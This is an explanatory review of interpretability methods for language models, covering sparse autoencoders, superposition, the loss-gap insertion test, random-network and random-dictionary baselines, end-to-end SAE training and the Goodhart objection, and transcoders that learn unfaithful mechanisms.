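# Designing neural networks for interpretability: effects on performance and on the faithfulness of extracted features

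## What extracted features are, and what they can be faithful to

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each controlled by many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Interpretability research tries to recover that method. Mechanistic interpretability, surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), studies the computations inside a network as well as its behaviour.

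Researchers usually apply interpretability tools to a network already trained for other purposes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variables in the resulting explanations to make its predictions. An alternative is to change the network, during or after training, so that the tools work better on it. Any such change raises the questions of whether the network kept its performance and whether the extracted features still describe the network one set out to understand. "Performance" and "describe" each have more than one meaning here, so both need defining first.

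### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, this list has 2,304 entries. Most layers add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and "the activation at layer 12" usually means that total after twelve layers. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for every possible next token.

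One could try to read an activation entry by entry. This mostly fails, since a single entry, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things (researchers call such neurons polysemantic). A better candidate for the unit of meaning is a feature: a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually modelled as a direction in the space of activations. "This text is in French" might correspond to one particular pattern across all 2,304 numbers, and the strength of that pattern in an activation would then indicate how strongly the property is present. In symbols, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries is a weighted sum of feature directions,

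$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength. For any given token almost all the $a_j$ are zero, because few properties apply to any one word.

The number of features $m$ may be much larger than $n$, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than dimensions some directions must overlap, and a reading taken along one of them picks up part of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the unwanted part interference and show that the method of reading greatly affects how well a feature can be recovered. Suppose two features share a single dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number. If only the first is present, with strength 3, the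 network stores 3; if only the second is present, with strength 2, it stores −2. Keeping the positive part of the number recovers the first feature exactly in both cases. This method fails only when both features are present, and if each occurs independently in one token out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand tokens. As the features become rarer, the fraction of their variance that this reading misses goes to zero. A purely linear reading, which can only rescale and shift the stored number, never recovers more than half of the variance.

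Sparsity therefore makes superposition workable, and it also gives researchers a way to look for the features. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers might recover that list by searching for one that explains many activations with only a few directions each. Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that such a list exists. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network could store its features in perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, and its neurons would look just as polysemantic.

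### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the large one. Its mathematics comes from decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early demonstrations on language models. The form below is the one now in common use.

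An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the activation:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of the long list is a latent. It has a strength $z_j$, which depends on the token, and a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. The set of all the directions is the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Its simplest form, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation. The number active on a token, called the L0, might be 160, or about one in 460.

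Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals 1.2 of the horizontal direction plus 1.6 of the vertical one, and it also equals 2 of the slanted one. Both reconstructions are exact, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.28 for the two-latent version and 0.20 for the one-latent version, so training favours the single slanted direction. Training also favours slightly understating its strength, because lowering it from 2 to 1.95 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error.

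This shrinkage is a known defect of the penalty, and newer SAEs enforce sparsity by other rules. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compares them. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and zeroes the others. BatchTopK fixes the total for a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can keep more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes the latent when its activation falls below it.

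Whatever the rule, the loss has no term for meaning or for what the later layers of the network do with the activation. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly hope that, for every true feature direction $\mathbf{f}_j$, the dictionary will come to contain some direction close to it. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and showing that it matches one requires further evidence.

### The insertion test

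An SAE can reproduce most of an activation and still lose a small component that the network depends on heavily, because squared error weights all parts equally. Researchers therefore also test the SAE inside the network. They run a text through the network, replace each token's activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Then they measure how much worse the predictions become.

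The measure of prediction is the loss of the language model: the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss gap is the difference

$$\Delta = L(\text{network with } \hat{\mathbf{x}} \text{ in place of } \mathbf{x}) - L(\text{network}).$$

In one measurement, Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 2.476 nats on its own and about 2.60 with an SAE inserted, a gap of about 0.124 nats. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 8.4% and 7.4% for the correct token. Inserting the SAE thus lowers that probability by about an eighth, which is a noticeable loss of skill.

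Some studies, including *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025), report a different figure, the "loss recovered", which compares the gap with the rise in loss from replacing the activations with zeros. That rise is usually large, so this figure can make an SAE look better than the gap alone would. If zeros raised the loss by 10 nats, for example, a gap of 0.124 would be just over 1% of the rise, and the SAE would look nearly perfect. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE is a stricter measure, because two sets of predictions can have the same average loss and still differ on individual tokens. An SAE can also be trained on this divergence directly.

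The gap also depends on where the SAE is inserted. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed about a token so far, so an SAE inserted there must reconstruct all of it. An SAE on the output of a single sublayer replaces only that sublayer's contribution and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, so the gap will tend to be smaller for the same quality of reconstruction.

Following a computation from layer to layer requires SAEs at several layers at once. The same test extends to this case by inserting all the SAEs, running the network, and subtracting the original loss from the resulting loss. This joint gap can't be calculated by adding up the gaps for the individual SAEs. The SAE at layer 12, for example, was trained on activations from an intact network. When another SAE is inserted at layer 5, layer 12 receives slightly inaccurate inputs, and its SAE has to encode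 activations unlike those it was trained on. The errors can compound or partly cancel across layers, so the joint gap has to be measured directly.

Researchers can avoid the damage altogether by keeping the reconstruction error when they edit latents. In the method Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, the researcher changes some latents from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$ and adds only the decoded difference to the activation, giving $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W^{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$. This isolates the effect of the edit. But with no edit, the network runs exactly as it did before, so the loss gap is zero however poor the SAE is. A study that uses this method needs other evidence that its latents account for what the network does.

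In this test, performance can mean how well the network predicts on its own or how well it predicts with the tool inserted. Only the second can change if the network is left untouched, but modifying the network can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a change to Gemma-2-2B lowered its loss with the SAE inserted from 2.600 to 2.570 but raised its loss without the SAE from 2.476 to 2.550 (the modified figures are invented). The gap between the two losses would shrink from 0.124 to 0.020, but the model would be worse for everyone who runs it without an SAE. A network that ignored its input would have no gap at all. A claim that a change improved interpretability without reducing performance therefore requires both losses, each compared with the original network's.

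### Four questions inside the word "faithful"

Authors in this field often describe their features as faithful, and the word covers at least four different questions.

- a. Description fit: does the description fit the network from which researchers extracted it?
- b. Output match: does a modified network make the same predictions as the original?
- c. Internal match: does the modified network reach its predictions by the same intermediate steps as the original?
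- d. Label accuracy: is the human label true of the feature?

Description fit concerns one network and one set of latents. The loss gap is incomplete evidence about it. A small gap means that the latents together preserve what the later layers need, but the network itself may not use those particular directions.

Output match and internal match compare two networks, which can match in their outputs but not internally. Similarly, a pocket calculator and a printed multiplication table agree on every product in the table, but the calculator computes the products and the table only lists them. If researchers retrain a network so that an SAE fits it better, they may get an excellent description of the modified network, and predictions very close to those of the original, even though the original works differently inside. A good description of the modified network is what someone needs if they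 plan to use that network from now on, but explaining why the original behaved as it did requires internal match, which is the hardest of the four to establish.

A network designed from scratch to be interpretable has no earlier, uninterpretable version whose outputs or internal steps it could match. The language model of Madsen and colleagues, who also formally define faithfulness, is an example. Output match and internal match become relevant only when someone applies a finding from such a network to ordinary ones.

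Label accuracy is another separate matter. In Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that concerns apostrophes that come before an "s". The label "apostrophe" would be too broad, even though nearly all of the latent's strong activations fall on apostrophes. The latent is inactive on many apostrophes, and the same dictionary contains two others that cover contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". When the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the activation, the next token that lost the most support was "s". The example also shows that a label can describe either the text that activates a latent or the latent's effect on the prediction.

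Interventions like this removal are better evidence than a list of examples, but they can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others, in which an edit acted along a direction made of two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route the network had not been using. An intervention can also miss a feature that the network does use, because removing it may change nothing if the network has another route to the same result.

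Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, use slightly different categories. They distinguish the recovery of true features, the meaning of a feature, its role in the mechanism and its usefulness for a task. Usefulness is worth separating from the other three because a latent can work well for steering or classifying text without being a step in the network's own computation.

### Interpretability scores against random baselines

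Much of the evidence that one network is more interpretable than another consists of automated scores, but a high score does not necessarily indicate faithfulness. Cunningham and colleagues describe the standard procedure. A language model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. A language model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, scores ranged from −0.11, for a latent described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one that responds mainly to the digit 5.

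The score is designed to measure only how accurately a label describes what causes a feature to activate. Two groups have tested how much else it measures, one by randomising the network under study and the other by randomising the SAE.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several versions of each of a range of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model, and another was the model before its first training step. A third replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a fourth did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A control version kept the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token occurred. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents per dimension. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each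 SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain them, and scored the explanations by how well the same model could use them to tell correctly marked passages from incorrectly marked ones.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the explainability scores for latents from the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The similarity was weaker in the smallest models, where the random networks scored noticeably lower. The similarity held up when the group trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size.

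The latents themselves explain much of this. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, one sampled latent responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". A random network still passes along the identity of its input word, and an SAE can pick that up. Such latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions are easy to apply, so they score well. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread stayed low in the random networks but grew from layer to layer in the trained network, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. Only the trained network had latents that covered many different tokens and were still easy to explain, a difference hidden by the average score.

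Heap and colleagues note that a random network does perform a computation of sorts, and that a latent for "papers" might describe it faithfully. That seems right, but even if the label is accurate and the description fits, there is no learned computation for it to describe. Another of their results is more direct evidence against using the interpretability score as a measure of fit. They trained deliberately poor SAEs on the one-billion-parameter Pythia, with only two latents per dimension and four active per token. These SAEs did clearly worse than the good ones on explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) and on the insertion test, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

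Earlier studies, however, found differences between trained and random networks in particular settings. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, which agrees with the larger difference that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Work on transformers trained on chess games found that SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because words already correspond to concepts and most words are rare, so the input has sparse, meaningful structure before the network processes it. They offer toy models in support but leave the cause open.

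The other test keeps the network and randomises the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, for which the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were common and most were rare, which is closer to what researchers see in practice, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent. An SAE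 can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so the group compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the dictionary directions are random and training adjusts only the encoder. In a "frozen encoder" SAE, each latent responds to a random pattern of inputs, and training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary. In a "soft-frozen decoder" SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). If the standard tests measured how well an SAE discovers features, the ordinary SAE should easily beat all three. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents, averaged over three training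 runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately one well-chosen latent can classify texts, such as by topic or sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps latents between tokens, for example from "Tokyo" into "Paris", and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Automated interpretability measures the accuracy of predictions made from a latent's description. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on this test and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

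These numbers don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. That claim relies on choosing the best baseline separately for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The soft-frozen SAE, the best baseline overall, may also owe part of its success to training, which has considerable room to tilt its dictionary towards real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically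 have a similarity of about 0.02.

The editing test also has a weakness. Its score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about one half. In one configuration on Llama-3-8B, the frozen-decoder SAE explained no variance and performed at chance in probing, but still scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs, trained and handicapped, score between 0.49 and 0.52. Similar scores near one half are little evidence about the features. The layer 12 results are informative because the trained SAE reaches 0.72 there, and the fully random dictionary falls well behind.

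Even with these qualifications, the results are a problem for anyone who relies on a score alone. A dictionary of random directions came within 0.03 of a learned one at probing, and a dictionary tied to random directions came within 0.02 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to size, because among tens of thousands of latents some will line up with a given concept by chance. They also suspect that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a very large stock of random directions, but they have not confirmed this. The insertion test has a similar problem, since the soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type on the language model's loss and sometimes did better.

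Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained networks may well capture more than SAEs on random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues direct their criticism at the evaluations, so neither group concludes that SAEs find nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the two experiments as complementary controls, which is sensible because a random network shows how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture before any learning, while a random SAE shows how much comes from having a very large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three handicapped versions alongside any new SAE, on the same data, and comparing the results separately for each test.

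## Training the autoencoder on the network's outputs

Researchers usually train an SAE to minimise squared error and then judge it by the loss gap, although a low squared error doesn't guarantee a small gap. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs to match the network's predictions. They froze all the language model's weights, so the model's own performance could not change. This isolates a risk of training to match outputs, which is that a different internal process may produce the same outputs.

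The argument for training on the network's outputs is that squared error counts the large components of an activation whether or not the network uses them. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 768 entries per activation, the direction along which activations before layer 10 vary most has huge values at the first token of a text. When Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction at later tokens with its value from an unrelated text, the predictions barely changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variation. A standard SAE still uses latents to reproduce this component accurately. On a map of latents arranged by similarity, one region of latents pointing away from this direction held 593 from the standard SAE and 2 from an SAE trained on the network's predictions.

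### The three losses

Let $\mathbf{x}_l$ be the activation at layer $l$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_l$ the SAE's reconstruction of it. Braun and colleagues call the standard loss local: the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}_l - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_l\|_2^2$ plus the usual sparsity penalty, written here as $\phi\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$. The end-to-end loss drops the reconstruction error. The researchers insert $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_l$ into the network, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ with the original probabilities $\mathbf{y}$:

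$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi\|\mathbf{z}\|_1 .$$

The SAE is trained to match the network's own predictions rather than the token that actually came next, so training does not reward it for correcting the network's mistakes.

The KL term can be zero even when the SAE reconstructs the wrong activation. Suppose the activation has two entries, and the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1) + \text{ReLU}(h_2)$. If the true activation is (2, 0) and the SAE returns (0, 2), the layer outputs 2 in both cases, so the predictions are identical and the KL divergence is zero. The sparsity penalty is also the same, because either version needs only one latent of strength 2. But the squared error is $(2-0)^2 + (0-2)^2 = 8$, and the output now comes from $h_2$ instead of $h_1$. Anyone who traced the computation through this SAE would conclude that the output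 depends on $h_2$. In the original network, $h_2$ is already zero on this input, so setting it to zero would change nothing.

Braun and colleagues recognised this risk and tested a loss that adds the errors in the activations at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi\|\mathbf{z}\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_k - \mathbf{x}_k\|_2^2 .$$

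Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ when the SAE is at layer $l$, and $\beta$ weights the added term. We call an SAE trained on this loss a downstream SAE.

In the example, the downstream term detects the changed route because the residual stream carries the layer's inputs forward. If the layer writes its sum into a third entry and leaves the other two in place, the original stream then holds (2, 0, 2) and the stream with the SAE holds (0, 2, 2). The squared difference is 8 again, so the loss now rises even though the predictions agree. If the layer passed on only its sum, both versions would hold a single 2 and the term would be zero. The downstream term can therefore detect a changed route only if the change alters the activations between layers. Different neurons inside a layer could still compute the same output without the term detecting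 it.

The term also penalises errors that the residual stream carries forward but no later layer uses. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may push the SAE towards features that matter less to the network's predictions.

### Results on two small language models

In the main experiments, Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6, using about 410 million tokens of web text. They tried many sparsity settings, then picked one SAE of each type so that their loss gaps were similar. They counted a latent as in use if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

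| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE uses 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE for the same gap. It uses 1.9 times as many as the downstream SAE, but the downstream SAE has a smaller gap, so the ratio would be higher at an equal gap. The pattern holds at layer 2, where the local SAE has 73.5 active latents, the end-to-end SAE 33.4 and the downstream SAE 36.2. At layer 10 the counts are 162.7, 62.3 and 70.2, although the end-to-end and downstream SAEs have slightly larger gaps than the local one there. When the SAEs are compared at the same number of active latents, between 50 and 300, the end-to-end and downstream SAEs both have less than 45% of the local SAE's gap.

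The new SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local SAE. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain their advantage, since the local SAE didn't noticeably improve with a larger dictionary or with twice as much training text.

Braun and colleagues also ran some of the experiments on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on short, simple stories. The end-to-end SAE again needed fewer latents than the local one. But they trained few downstream SAEs on this model and skipped several of the analyses, so the evidence about routes, seeds and interpretability comes from GPT-2 small.

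The end-to-end SAE reproduced the network's predictions, but the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals. The downstream SAE had errors close to the local SAE's in the later layers, as expected from its loss. Some of the difference is only in scale. For tokens after the first in a text, the end-to-end SAE at layer 6 returned activations with on average 31% of their original length, against 56% for the downstream SAE and 92% for the local one. GPT-2 rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it, which partly corrects for this shrinkage, but the contributions that later layers add to the stream are still too large relative to the shrunken part. When the researchers normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAE's were much closer to the originals, but the overall pattern remained.

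None of the losses directly trains SAEs to find the same directions from different random seeds, so comparing seeds provides separate evidence about the dictionaries. In the example above, nothing in the end-to-end loss favours (2, 0) over (0, 2), so the random starting point could decide between them. Consistent with this, end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds performed about equally well but had quite different directions. Local SAEs from different seeds found similar directions, and so did downstream SAEs. A description of one end-to-end latent may therefore partly reflect that SAE's random starting point. However, stability across seeds does not prove that a direction is important, since a local SAE can reliably represent one that hardly matters to the predictions.

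To compare the interpretability of the downstream and local SAEs, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each SAE and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict the latents' activations from the descriptions. When the SAEs had similar numbers of active latents, their average scores differed by at most 0.03 at the three layers tested, and no difference was significant. When they had similar loss gaps, the downstream SAE scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The new objective therefore did not make these latents harder to describe. The comparison doesn't cover the end-to-end SAE, whose latents are the most doubtful. Heap and colleagues also found that such scores can stay about the same when an SAE fits the network badly.

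### The Goodhart objection

The loss gap was already a common measure of SAE quality before anyone trained on it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge the objection that training on it runs into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answer that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

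This would settle the matter if the only aim were to account for performance. But accounting for performance is at best a necessary condition for explaining how the network works, and the (0, 2) reconstruction meets it perfectly. The end-to-end SAE seems to be a real case of what the objection predicts, since it did better than the local SAE on the targeted measure but worse on later activations and stability across seeds. The case for the downstream SAE is stronger. Its low error at later layers is weak evidence because training targeted that error too, but its stability across seeds and interpretability scores are better evidence because they were not part of its loss.

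In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) looked for a way to get the same gains with less compute. He trained SAEs on squared error and switched to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. At each step he rescaled the KL term to the size of the squared error, so that the two counted equally. This closed 20 to 50% of the loss gap, and on Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at every sparsity level except the sparsest, which had 20 active latents.

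Karvonen then tested the SAEs on tasks that were not part of the training loss. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning substantially improved results on probing with single latents and on the editing test that changes a city's country while keeping its language. It worsened results on a task that involves removing latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation. Results also varied with the type of SAE. If a smaller loss gap reliably meant better features, the gains would probably be more uniform.

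His other experiments suggest that the gap may shrink without much change in the features. Adjusting the SAE's weights by a matrix of rank 2, a very restricted change, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Small corrections, applied after the SAE, gave about 60%, and combining them with fine-tuning added little. Fine-tuning the language model around a fixed SAE brought similar gains but altered the network under study. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on squared error share a common, easily corrected source of error. If he is right, the gain need not come from an alternative route and is less suspicious, but a smaller gap is also weaker evidence of better features.

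The loss gap had weaknesses as a metric even before SAEs were trained to reduce it. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on loss and KL divergence. The reply to the Goodhart objection is therefore reasonable for SAEs that are also trained to match the network's internal activations, but much weaker for an SAE trained on outputs alone.

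### Transcoders that predict correctly by another mechanism

An SAE describes what an activation contains. To trace a computation, researchers also need to describe what each layer does, and they often do this with a transcoder, a sparse network that takes a layer's input and predicts its output. It usually replaces the MLP, the sublayer that processes each token separately through a wide row of neurons. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that errors of mechanism are more serious in transcoders than in SAEs. An SAE with understandable latents and good reconstructions gives a valid account of what the activations contain, even if the account is awkward to work with, but a transcoder can have understandable latents and accurate outputs and still compute those outputs differently from the original layer, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

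Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, built a case in which the right mechanism is known. The original network takes the absolute value of each entry in a list, using two neurons per entry, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Trained on lists of mostly zeros and some random numbers, the transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs copies of one list $\mathbf{p}$, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional latent, which contributes

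$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b).$$

This latent memorises $\mathbf{p}$, although the original network processes $\mathbf{p}$ like any other input. It forms because using one latent for $\mathbf{p}$ instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ (values chosen for illustration), the latent alone gives the correct output for $\mathbf{p}$, which is (1, 1, 1) in the first three entries. If the first entry of the input drops to 0.9, the original network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because all three of its outputs depend on the sum of the inputs.

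Olah proposes a remedy that uses this difference in sensitivity. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $\mathbf{p}$, the original's Jacobian for the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the latent's is all ones. "Jacobian matching" adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss, here $6 \times 1^2 = 6$. Computing full Jacobians for a large network would take too much computation, so the method compares the effects of small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average.

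In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, though some of the remaining latents were slightly off. Olah expects difficulties in real networks. A transcoder could match the right sensitivities using latents that have large weights but are barely active, and so incur little sparsity penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable, because superposition gives the original network's Jacobian many small sensitivities that don't correspond to any feature. He describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in its claims.

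Olah points out that this problem is limited in ordinary transcoders, because each one replaces a single step and the result must be correct after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms would have to be nearly the same if their memory contents agreed after every operation. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because a latent that reads the input of one layer can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) trained one on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Instead,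 eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, whereas the original network can't produce the answer if its second-layer neuron is removed.

The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it rises much more when another latent activates than when an active one writes to another layer. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found more than three times as many active latents in the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder as in later layers, but no such imbalance when each layer had a separate transcoder. They call this indirect evidence because GPT-2's true circuits are unknown. One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it predicts the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test on non-binary values. Lange and colleagues replied that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input, so even that test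 could miss a difference in mechanism.

Interventions on the original network provide a partly independent check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model first represents Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear in the original model. Šekrst and Geld note that the check is incomplete because the manipulated features belong to the transcoder.

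### Pruned neurons compared with transcoders

Transcoders may learn mechanisms that the network does not use, so one alternative is to use the network's own neurons, keeping only the most strongly active ones on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, typically keeping about 50 neurons and counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. On Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone gave poor predictions and a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the MLP's output. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output, using both reconstruction error and KL divergence, without changing the neurons.

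With this light correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The result held across several model families. Further correction terms reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour, which agrees with what Braun and colleagues found for local SAEs. But the comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are ordinarily trained on reconstruction alone. Karvonen's results suggest that a brief fine-tune on KL divergence could also improve a transcoder.

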